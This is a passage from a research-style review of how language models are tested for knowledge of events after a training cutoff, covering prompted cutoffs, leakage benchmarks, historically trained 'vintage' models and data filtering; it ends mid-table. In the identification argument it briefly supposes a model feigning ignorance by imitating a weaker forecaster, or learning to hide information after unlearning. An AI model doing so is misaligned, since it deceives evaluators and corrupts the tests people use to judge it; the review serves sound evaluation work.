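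### The identification argument

The refusals and lower scores in the GDP test look like signs that the instruction worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no output from the model can show this. Let θ₁ be the model's actual parameters, and let θ₀ be the parameters that the same training would have produced from text up to the chosen date. For a question *Q* and an instruction *P*, the tester wants to know

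wanted answer = *f*(*Q*; θ₀),

but can only observe

observed answer = *f*(*Q*, *P*; θ₁).

Suppose a model is told to ignore its knowledge of events after a certain date, then asked to forecast whether something will happen that later did. If it forecasts that the event will happen, it may have followed the instruction and shown skill, or it may have repeated what it remembered. If it forecasts that the event will not happen, it may have followed the instruction and made a mistake. But it may also have used its later knowledge to imitate a less accurate forecaster, for instance by repeating what people expected at the time.

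The model's outputs therefore can't rule out any possible answer as the wanted one. In statistical terms, the wanted answer is not identified. Trying more instructions doesn't help, because the proof covers any set of them. Training the model to forget later events doesn't help either if the tester sees only its outputs, because the model may have learned to hide the information instead of forgetting it.

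Some researchers instead remove names and dates from the input, to keep the model from linking the text to an outcome in its training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this on the opening statements of earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Even where it couldn't name the company, it might have recognised the industry or the state of the economy.

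### Leakage on ExAnte's four tasks

*ExAnte* measures how often models break a date limit. The models had to write facts about Wikipedia topics, predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, give the exact dates of unexpected events, and list notable research papers published before the limit. For prices and event dates, the researchers first checked that the model could give the answer without a limit, since otherwise it would have nothing to leak. They counted a price as leaked if it was within 3% of the real one, and an event date as leaked if it was correct.

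The table gives leakage rates for a prompt that only sets the date, followed by those for a prompt that also forbids later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Events a week after the limit | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Events a year after the limit | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
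| Wikipedia facts | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| Research papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

The explicit ban greatly reduced leakage on share prices and, for two of the models, on event dates. It made little difference to the Wikipedia facts, and two models leaked more papers with the ban than without it. One reason may be that the cutoff for papers falls partway through a year, so the model has to recall roughly when in the year each paper came out. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found a similar weakness with economic statistics. Models could often recall individual release dates, but across many series a model was likely, on any given day, to treat some unreleased figures as already available. A model that follows the instruction can therefore still leak information by misdating it.

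A low leakage rate can be misleading, as the share price results show. With the ban in place, GPT-4o's predictions differed from analysts' forecasts by $491 on average, up from $72 without it. The model avoided the real prices, but many of its answers must have been useless as forecasts.

The event questions may overstate the problem, because their wording reveals that the event has happened. One asks the model to assume that it is January 28, 2012 and give the date when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. (The ship ran aground on January 13, so a correct answer to this example would not be leakage at all. It may be a misprint.)

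### When the later event is only a cause

A question can also depend on a later event that it doesn't mention. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking when the Tokyo Olympics will take place, with a cutoff of 2018. The right answer is 2020, as then planned, so the model has to ignore both the actual date, 2021, and the pandemic that caused the delay.

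They collected 689 questions of this causal kind, 675 about facts that had changed, such as who is US president, and 303 about words with new meanings, such as "TikTok". For the causal and factual questions, the model chose between an answer that fits its real cutoff and one that fits the prompted cutoff, and the instruction succeeded if it made the model switch to the second answer. For words, the instruction succeeded if the model's definition moved closer to the old meaning.

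Across two prompts, three models without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B) had an average success rate of 82.5% for facts and 70.0% for words, but only 19.2% for causal questions. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the prompt.

But a model can switch answers while still having the later information. If its training data covered the postponement, it can infer that someone in 2018 would have said 2020, and information about what went wrong may even make this easier. The test therefore measures how well a model can give the answer expected at an earlier date, which is a different ability from forecasting without information about the outcome.

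### Recall-based prompts

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved on these results by adding short steps to one of Gao and colleagues' prompts. In "self-recall", the model writes a sentence restating its cutoff before it answers. In "question-recall", it writes a sentence of relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The table shows how often three models answered the causal questions correctly for the prompted date.

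| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With self-recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With self-recall, then question-recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Using both recall steps together raised the rate by 9 to 20 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning halved it for GPT-4o. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff.

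These rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones. When Asai and colleagues counted any change of answer as a success, GPT-4o scored 56.7% with the instruction alone. In the original study, it scored 14.4% with the same prompt. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. The difference is about twice as large as the biggest gain from the recall steps, so the choice of questions and other test settings may matter more than the prompt.

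They also built a test from 900 historical events since the 13th century. The model had to say whether a named event had ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before the event. Llama 3.3 70B was right 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both recall steps, and the improvement held at all ten intervals. However, the right answer under these cutoffs is always "no", so a prompt that only made the model more likely to say "no" would also raise the score. Detecting this would require questions with cutoffs after the event.

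### Whether models know what they know

If models could reliably identify the outcomes they know, testers could drop those questions and keep the rest. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested this with US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. The model chose from three or four possible values for each fact. In a separate prompt, it chose again and also stated whether it knew the value or was guessing. The accuracy score excluded facts that could be answered correctly by repeating the previous month's figure, and it weighted interest-rate decisions so that always choosing "unchanged" would score poorly. Chance accuracy was therefore about 27%.

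GPT-5 got 76% of the scored facts right but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It got 61% of the scored facts that it said it didn't know right. If a tester kept only the facts that GPT-5 said it didn't know, 46% of the facts from before the end of its measured knowledge would remain. GPT-5 gets 75% of these right, compared with 33% of the facts from after that point that it said it didn't know. The filter would remove many memorised answers, but GPT-5 could still answer most of the remaining questions correctly, probably from memory.

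Models also vary in how accurately they report where their knowledge ends. GPT-5's accuracy and how often it reported knowing outcomes both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept reporting that it knew outcomes until early 2023.

The researchers then told the models to assume it was the end of the month before each outcome and to answer as they would have on that date. GPT-5's claims to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama also stopped claiming knowledge almost entirely, while DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know more than before (46%, up from 37%). Accuracy hardly changed for any of these three models. The instruction affected how the models described their answers but had almost no effect on which values they chose.

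This instruction was mild because it didn't forbid using later knowledge and the models had to pick a value. In the GDP test, GPT-4o had a stricter instruction in the user's message and could refuse, and it refused most of the time.

### Can better prompts answer the argument?

Supporters of prompted cutoffs can fairly point out that the identification argument assumes the tester has only the model's outputs on past questions. With an outside reference, such as a control model or the model's own scores after its real cutoff, the tester can estimate how much later knowledge still affects the answers. The tester can then measure how well a given prompt works, and a different prompt might work better.

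Most such measurements so far have found prompts inadequate. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* told nine models to use only information from before January 1, 2023, and compared their forecasts on 201 questions resolved before all the models' cutoffs and 276 resolved after them. The models should have done about equally well on both sets if the instruction had worked, but it closed only 48% of the gap, ranging from 33% for geopolitics to 91% for business. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the remaining gap in Brier score was larger for reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067), although 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no visible information from after the specified date.

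Some of the remaining gap may not be leakage. The older questions resolved by April 2024 and the newer ones after January 2025. A model that completely ignored later knowledge would forecast at most about 15 months ahead on the older questions and at least two years ahead on the newer ones, so it should do worse on those. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, but they made their forecasts within two weeks of each question opening.

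Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose stated cutoff was in September, did worse, with a score of 0.204. On questions that neither model could have memorised, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23). DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 therefore probably came from information it had been told to ignore.

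Other comparisons found a similar pattern. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 was right on 83% of the facts from its period of knowledge even with the date instruction, but on only 39% of later ones. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's prompted "forecasts" of past US inflation were comparable to existing benchmarks, while its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate. Newer models are affected too. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Jia showed, hid or shifted the date on monthly economic data and found that seeing the date triggered hindsight in all six models of the 2026 generation.

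Reasoning models did better than other models on Gao and colleagues' causal questions but had larger gaps in forecasting. Both results make sense if reasoning helps a model work out what someone without later knowledge would say but doesn't help it disregard the outcome when it sets a probability. The recall-based prompts may have the same limitation. Asai and colleagues tested whether answers fit the prompted date, so their gains don't show that the prompts would make forecasts less influenced by known outcomes.

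Researchers with access to a model's internals can adjust them as well as the prompt. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) describes amplifying internal features linked to awareness of time while a model predicted company takeovers and what would drive growth in the drug industry. This reduced leakage while keeping scores on two general tests above 90% of normal, but stronger amplification badly degraded the answers. The researchers measured leakage by the later details in the model's responses, so a response without such details could still draw on later knowledge.

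### Where a prompted cutoff is good enough

A prompted cutoff is adequate for producing text that fits a date, provided nobody will treat the text's accuracy as evidence of foresight. For example, a teacher might ask a model to play a diplomat in 1913, or a writer might want a first draft describing a company as it was in 2015. A success rate of about 80% on changed facts is useful for these tasks, but someone should still check the dates in anything that has to be accurate.

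For research on old documents, Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Extracted names, dates and reported figures usually would not change, so later knowledge does little harm to that kind of task, with or without a cutoff instruction. A judgement about the tone of a 2007 housing article could change, because a model that knows about the 2008 crash may find the article more negative. A cutoff instruction might reduce this effect, but the tester could not tell by how much from the answers alone.

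A prompted cutoff is not enough for measuring forecasting skill. Questions from after the model's real cutoff are much safer, provided there are enough of them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against relying on past questions with a few newer ones as a check, because even a large memorisation effect can go undetected in a small sample. Another option is to use a model whose training data actually ended early. A tester who has only past questions can still remove some of the obvious leaks with the instruction and date checks like those in TimeSPEC. The tester should then estimate the remaining leakage with a control model before reporting a score.

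## Testing models trained only on older text

A vintage model learns only from text from before a chosen date, so unlike a model with a prompted cutoff, it should have no later information to ignore. If it forecasts a later event correctly, the forecast must come from the older text, the wording of the question or luck.

A cutoff far in the past also gives testers many more facts to choose from. They have only a few months of post-cutoff news for a newly released model, but almost a century of later events for a model whose training text ends in 1930. Nobody in 1930 could have foreseen most of those events. An error of a few months in the cutoff can spoil a test on recent news but hardly matters for a question about the moon landing.

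Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used this gap to test whether a model can learn something entirely new. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from 1991, and then set them new programming problems. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a small share, always with one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In one case the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Memorisation is a very unlikely explanation for this modest success, though it would be the first thing to suspect if the model had been trained on the modern web.

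Testers can run a vintage model without search tools or news in its system prompt, so if its output still includes a fact from after its cutoff, the most likely cause is a fault in its training data.

### The models

Levine and colleagues built Talkie-1930, the largest of the historical models in the table below, and chose the end of 1930 as its cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text ends just before the First World War. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained much smaller models on Polish text and documented the data cleaning in unusual detail.

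Finance researchers have built series of models with yearly training cutoffs, so someone testing a trading strategy on news from 2015 can use a model whose training text ends in 2014. The main series are ChronoGPT, DatedGPT and PIT (for "point in time"). He, Lv and colleagues (2025) introduced the chat versions of ChronoGPT in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced DatedGPT in *DATEDGPT*, and Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) introduced PIT in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*.

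| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, mostly books from Harvard Library | 1913 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, mostly periodicals | 1918 |
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 70 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers | Each year, 1999–2024 |
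| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens of web text for each model | Each year, 2013–2024 |
| PIT | 1.5 and 4 billion | Up to 1 trillion tokens of web text | Each year, 2013–2024 |

An early cutoff usually means a weaker model, because there is less text to train on. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning where guessing scores 25%, TypewriterLM got 36.1% and Talkie 49.8%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 65.9%. Some of that gap comes from the questions' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues had some of the questions rewritten in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

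Training only on older text reduces performance less when the cutoff is recent, because far more text is available. Kelly and colleagues' larger 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven standard tests, compared with 66.1% for LLaMA-7B, a bigger model with no date limit.

### How later text gets in

Web text is fairly easy to date because a crawler records when it fetched each page. Yan and colleagues filter DatedGPT's data by this crawl date. That data comes from FineWeb, a larger collection that Kelly and colleagues used. They describe its dates as publication dates, which would be a weaker guarantee of the text's age because pages can be edited after publication. The dates in both collections are probably crawl dates, in which case the papers differ only in how they describe them.

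Model makers rely on library catalogues to date printed text, and the catalogues can be wrong. Kocur's raw collection for 1800–1918 had 298,102 documents, of which 331 contained the string "hitler" and 641 the word "copyright". Thirteen of the documents came from the Internet Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, and the catalogue's date field did not show that any of them were modern.

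A catalogue can also give the correct date for a work when the text of the edition is newer. Levine and colleagues mention old books with modern introductions or footnotes, and translations cause the same problem. Wolne Lektury, a Polish online library that supplied some of Kocur's text, classifies books by the literary period of the original work. After training the models, Kocur found that 90 documents from the library were certainly later than 1918, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. These made up 0.04% of the training text. Counting every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 raises the figure to 0.38%, an upper limit for this source.

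Journal and yearbook volumes printed after the cutoff are harder to filter out. The records for TypewriterLM's main source give each item a primary date. For a book this is the year of printing, but for a series it may be the year of the first volume. A 1920 volume of a series that began in 1882 can therefore pass a filter with a 1913 cutoff.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers to this mistake. TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because of a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version dated the Civil Rights Act to 1964, and the likely source is the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which goes back to 1789. The final version did not reproduce that answer exactly.

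Both questions included part of the answer, since one named the new republic and the other stated that the act had abolished segregation. The year is therefore the strongest evidence of a leak. For Czechoslovakia, the model also gave the date November 27, but the suspected source gives October 18. In another case, TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919, and the researchers have not found the source of that answer.

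Digitisation also adds modern text. Scans of Harvard's books can include ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". This stamp reveals little about later history, but it shows that the filters didn't remove all the modern text.

Older text-recognition programs, which turn page images into text, make many spelling errors that slow down learning. Levine and colleagues found that training on these programs' output was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple automatic cleaning. Newer programs based on vision-language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page. Even a perfect catalogue would not prevent this, so Levine and colleagues are developing their own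 text-recognition system.

### What the filters miss

Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's data with a classifier that looks for anachronistic *n*-grams and removes whole documents. Some text from after the cutoff still got through. When asked who had been US president in 1936 and what important laws he had signed, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act.

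Roosevelt's name alone would be weak evidence of a leak, because he was already governor of New York in 1930 and a plausible future president. The names of three laws are much harder to guess. The model dated the second and third to 1935, although Congress passed all three in 1933, so it had apparently retained the names better than the dates. The answer came from the final model according to a caption in the announcement, but from an earlier 7-billion-parameter version according to the main text. The announcement also reports that the final model can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so the leaked text must extend to at least the mid-1940s.

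For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues wrote rules that delete library stamps, web addresses and title-page lines giving prices or publishers' addresses. These rules can remove modern additions to an old document but can't detect that a whole volume is too recent, which is why they missed the misfiled series.

Kocur's filter searches for modern content but has to allow for many false alarms. It excludes any document that contains unmistakable terms such as "gestapo" or publishers' marks such as ISBNs. Less reliable terms, such as "internet" and "komputer", count only if at least half of the relevant words have the newer Polish spelling *-cja* instead of *-cya*. Phrases such as "in the year 1936" are even weaker evidence, so the filter requires at least two such dates along with enough of the newer spelling.

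These precautions are necessary because old documents can look modern. The surname Stalin appeared in the press in 1914, and a loan from 1908 had repayments scheduled until 1968. In a scanned encyclopedia, the text-recognition software had misread 1289 as 1989.

Together with deduplication and some manual exclusions, the process removed 3,733 documents, or about 2.5% of the text. None of the unmistakable terms remained, but a later book that doesn't contain the listed terms can still pass, as the 90 later documents from Wolne Lektury did.

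### Modern influence in post-training

Post-training can also introduce later knowledge, because the example conversations that developers normally use are nearly all recent or written by a modern model.

Levine and colleagues began with historical material that has a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained Talkie to follow instructions better, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during this stage. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

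The judge can pass on modern preferences without stating any modern facts, because training favours the answers the judge rates highly. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in lists, like a web article. The conversations with Opus are another risk, because anything Opus mentions could in principle end up in the training text. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges.

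Luo and colleagues restricted the words in TypewriterLM's training answers instead. For a source passage *p*, let *V*(*p*) be the set of words in the passage and *A* a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". An answer *y* is acceptable only if

every word of *y* ∈ *V*(*p*) ∪ *A*,

with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. Numbers also have to appear in the passage. A program checks each answer and discards any that break the rule.

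Luo and colleagues first made 1,000 examples this way. Claude Opus wrote the matching questions, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The team then used these examples to train a copy of their 1913 model to write questions, which produced 287,860 more pairs after filtering. The "self-instruct" version of TypewriterLM was trained on this larger set, and the version called LIMA was trained on the small set plus 30 longer dialogues.

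Yan and colleagues use a similar rule for DatedGPT, with about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs from each year's web pages. The rule stops a modern model from adding new words to an answer, but it doesn't keep out later facts if the source passage is too recent. For example, a 1920 volume filed under 1882 could introduce facts from after 1882.

He et al. built ChronoGPT's chat training data by having GPT-4.1 screen existing modern examples. They kept an example only if GPT-4.1 was fully confident that it contained nothing from after 1999, and they used the same 425,000 examples for every yearly model. The screening works only if GPT-4.1 recognises every later idea. Sharing the examples may also have made the yearly models more alike, because even the 2024 version got its chat training from examples limited to pre-2000 knowledge.

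### Surprise at later events

Luo and colleagues built the History-Event benchmark to check whether vintage models contain information from after their cutoffs. It consists of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated between 1700 and 2025. The first check measures how improbable each event is according to a model. The researchers give the model a fixed opening phrase, followed by the event's description and year, and score only the description and year.

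The score is in bits per byte:

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × length in bytes).

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −ln *p* over the token probabilities *p*. It is measured in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. Scores are compared per byte rather than per token because different models split text into tokens of different lengths, while the number of bytes depends only on the text.

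On text held back from training, Kocur's largest model had an average NLL of 2.6726 nats per token, and tokens averaged 3.356 bytes. This converts to 2.6726 / (0.693 × 3.356), or about 1.15 bits per byte.

On History-Event, the untuned Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. The untuned TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 to 1.60. The scores began to rise shortly before each cutoff, probably because little of the training text discusses those last few years. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, had roughly level scores over most of the same period, so the later events were not simply harder to predict. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for Talkie with nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature. The rise was steepest for events in the 1950s and 1960s, after which the scores levelled off.

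These averages support the claim that most of the training text is old, but a few leaked events would hardly change them. The score depends on vocabulary as well as facts, so an unknown event described in familiar words can look unsurprising. In Kocur's tests, the Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte with the largest model, because each word was ordinary in 1900. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for Stalin's secret police, scored 8.17.

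Kocur reduces this problem by testing two kinds of models on fourteen later terms and fourteen from the period, each in a sentence written in an old-fashioned style. For the 107-million-parameter model, the later terms took 3.13 more bits per byte than the period terms. For a modern Polish model of similar size, they took 0.28 fewer. The difference of 3.41 between the models (95% interval 2.72 to 4.10) can't be due to the later sentences being harder for every model.

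Some of those later terms were also on the filter's list, so the result could have been due to the removal of those particular words. So Kocur tested 14 others that were not on the list, such as the Polish words for "penicillin" and "helicopter". The largest model assigned them probabilities about as low as those for the first set.

The model's free-form answers fit these scores. It put the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It also dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669.

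### Recall of later events

Luo and colleagues' second check tests whether the model knows what an event was and when it happened. They dropped 196 events whose descriptions contained a year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then answered the remaining 2,148 questions, and they kept the 1,744 for which it gave the right year and showed that it knew the event.

Gemini also graded the vintage models' answers in two ways. Relaxed grading requires at least some correct information that was not in the description, so a model gets no credit for repeating the question. Strict grading also requires the correct year. In the table, "earlier" and "later" mean before and after each model's own cutoff, and the last column divides later recall by earlier recall under relaxed grading.

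| Model | Earlier, strict | Later, strict | Earlier, relaxed | Later, relaxed | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Talkie, untuned | 2.9% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| TypewriterLM, self-instruct | 6.2% | 0.1% | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 3.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 0.9% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
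| TimeCapsuleLLM (cutoff 1875) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0% |

At first sight, the tuned Talkie leaks more than the self-instruct TypewriterLM, with 0.9% against 0.6%. But it also recalls far more of what it should know. To allow for this, let ℓ be the share of later events that leaked into the training data, and let *r* be the chance that a model recalls an event from its data. Then

later recall = ℓ × *r*, so ℓ = later recall / *r*.

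If leaked events are as easy to recall as earlier ones, recall of earlier events is an estimate of *r*. Dividing by this estimate gives 0.9 / 53.3, or about 1.7%, for Talkie and 0.6 / 20.3, or about 3.0%, for TypewriterLM, which reverses the order of the two models.

Neither order is certain, because the percentages are based on about nine later events for Talkie and seven for TypewriterLM. Chance variation in these counts alone gives 95% ranges of roughly 0.8% to 3.1% for Talkie and 1.2% to 6.1% for TypewriterLM. The estimates also vary from 1.5% to 6.6% across the three versions of TypewriterLM, even though they share the same pre-training data.

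The assumption of equal recall is also doubtful. A famous event from 1850 may appear in thousands of old documents, while a leaked one may appear in a single misfiled volume. The model would then be much less likely to recall the leaked event, so the estimate would understate the true share of leaked events.

Relaxed grading may have the opposite effect by counting good guesses as recall. For earlier events, about 65% of the tuned Talkie's answers that passed relaxed grading also passed strict grading. If its nine answers about later events were memories of the same quality, about six should have given the right year, but none did. Either the model remembers leaked events much less precisely, or most of the nine were informed guesses from the description. The Roosevelt answer fits the first explanation, since Talkie named the laws correctly but misdated two of them.

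The figures show no sign that post-training added many later facts to Talkie. Tuning tripled its recall of later facts, from 0.3% to 0.9%, but raised its recall of earlier facts about sixfold, from 8.8% to 53.3%. A simpler explanation is that tuning made the model better at answering questions about whatever it had learned.

### Why a weak model can look clean

TimeCapsuleLLM has the best leakage score in the table, with no later events recalled under either grading, but it also recalled only 0.5% of earlier events. If 10% of the 1,350 later events had leaked into its training data, a recall rate of 0.5% would produce an expected 1,350 × 0.10 × 0.005, or about 0.7, correct answers. The test would therefore miss this much leakage about half the time.

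A test for leakage needs a model that does well on facts from before its cutoff. The ChronoGPT series meets this condition for a small set of very famous facts. In tests by He and colleagues, each yearly model completed a list of US presidents and sentences about events such as the 2008 financial crisis. For presidents and events from before their cutoffs, the models were right in 67 of 83 cases and 76 of 80 cases, respectively. They never correctly named a president or event from after their cutoffs.

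The models recalled earlier events so well that their failure to recall later ones is good evidence against large leaks. It is weaker evidence against small leaks, because the tests covered only six elections and six events, and the researchers repeated them on models that shared much of their training text. A model could fail all of these questions and still have learned about a particular company's bankruptcy.

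### Measuring the benefit of hindsight

Yan and colleagues also used the yearly models to compare forecasts made with and without later knowledge. They collected 61,290 sets of company news headlines from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company on one day. A model rated each set as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price, and the researchers compared the ratings with the next day's return. They used the model from the year before each headline for the forecasts without hindsight, and the 2024 model for all the forecasts with hindsight.

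Hindsight appeared to help. A rise of one standard deviation in DatedGPT's rating went with a next-day return that was higher by 0.283 percentage points without hindsight and by 0.330 with it. To test the difference, they split the 2024 model's rating *s*ᵇ into the earlier model's rating *s*ᶠ and the remainder, and estimated

return = β₁*s*ᶠ + β₂(*s*ᵇ − *s*ᶠ) + other terms.

A positive β₂ means that the 2024 model's rating contains useful information that the earlier model's rating lacks. For DatedGPT, β₂ was clearly positive, at 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation.

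β₂ would also be positive if the 2024 model were simply better at reading headlines, so the extra information need not be memory of what happened. Yan and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because they trained each DatedGPT model from scratch on about the same amount of text. However, the 2024 model scored slightly higher than the 2013 model on general language tests (41.8 against 39.4), so some of the difference could be skill.

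He and colleagues found less sign of hindsight in ChronoGPT. The 2024 model did not trade best in every period, as it should have if later knowledge were a large advantage. They also compared ChronoGPT, using only models from before each year tested, with Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary model about twice the size. ChronoGPT's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.95 and Llama's was 1.76, so at least 54% of Llama's apparent skill could be achieved without hindsight. The remainder combines hindsight with any gains from Llama's larger size and training set, which this comparison can't separate.

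### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test for a vintage model. He suggested training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and checking whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would see success as a sign of general intelligence. 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, covers the proposal and some early attempts at similar tests.

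The exact cutoff year matters when testing whether a model could arrive at general relativity on its own. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and predicted that gravity bends light, but he had not yet described gravity as the curvature of space and time. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory with much of the final mathematics, so a cutoff at the end of that year, like TypewriterLM's, would be too late.

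The independent researcher Michael Hla tried a related test with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. As 张 recounts, Hla described physical phenomena to the model and gave it the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein reach general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting the phenomena. Even a good answer about gravity would have come partly from the prompt, because the thought experiment is newer than the model's training data.

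In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models lack an ability that was needed to discover general relativity. On this view, a model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences if given Einstein's starting assumptions, but the assumptions themselves are harder to reach because they did not follow logically from earlier physics and there was too little data to infer them as a pattern. Hla's results are consistent with this, but failures by a small vintage model are weak evidence about what a stronger one could do. However, in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan as calling this genuine conceptual progress, although it still built on ideas in the existing literature.

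If Zahavy is right about where the difficulty lies, even a tiny leak of later text could invalidate the test. Even if the model had never seen Einstein's equations, one sentence explaining that matter curves space and time could supply the missing assumption, and the rest would be deduction. Newspapers around the world printed such explanations after measurements of starlight during the 1919 eclipse supported the theory. General relativity is therefore much more likely to have leaked than a typical later event, so an average leakage rate of 2% or 3% would understate the risk.

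The problem with journals is also especially serious here. Einstein presented the final equations of general relativity in November 1915 in the proceedings of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, a series that began in 1882. A filter that relied on the first year of a series would date that volume to 1882 and keep it in the training data.

Even a small chance of a leak can greatly weaken a positive result. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 3% chance that the key idea leaked into the training text, and that the model would produce the theory 50% of the time with a leak and 1% of the time without one. The probability of both a leak and a success is 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015, and the probability of a success without a leak is 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097. If the model succeeds, the probability of a leak is therefore about 61%. If careful checks had reduced the chance of a leak to 0.1%, the same success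 would be about 95% likely to be a real discovery.

The makers of a vintage model can run these checks because they have the training data. They can search it for Einstein's later papers, the eclipse and the vocabulary of curved space-time, and inspect every volume of a series that continued past 1911. The search may miss paraphrases, so they should also test the model with questions about physics from 1912 to 1925 that don't mention gravity. If it can't answer these but can answer equally detailed questions about physics before 1911, a leak is less likely. If it fails on both, the check gives little reassurance. The most convincing test of any suspicious documents is to delete them, retrain the model and see whether it still produces the theory.

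## Testing with answers that did not exist at training time

A tester can also ask a model for something that nobody had produced when its training ended, such as a proof or a report of an unknown software flaw. This is the strongest test for novel content because the model can't have memorised a correct answer, and no web page contains one to copy.

Because a theorem is always true, it has no useful date at which it first became knowable. But a model can only memorise an answer that someone has recorded, so the tester needs to establish that nobody had written the answer down anywhere the training data could have reached.

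The answer also needs a check that doesn't depend on the model, because models can write convincing proofs of false statements. What counts as a good check depends on what is new:

| What is new | Example | What the training data may contain | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
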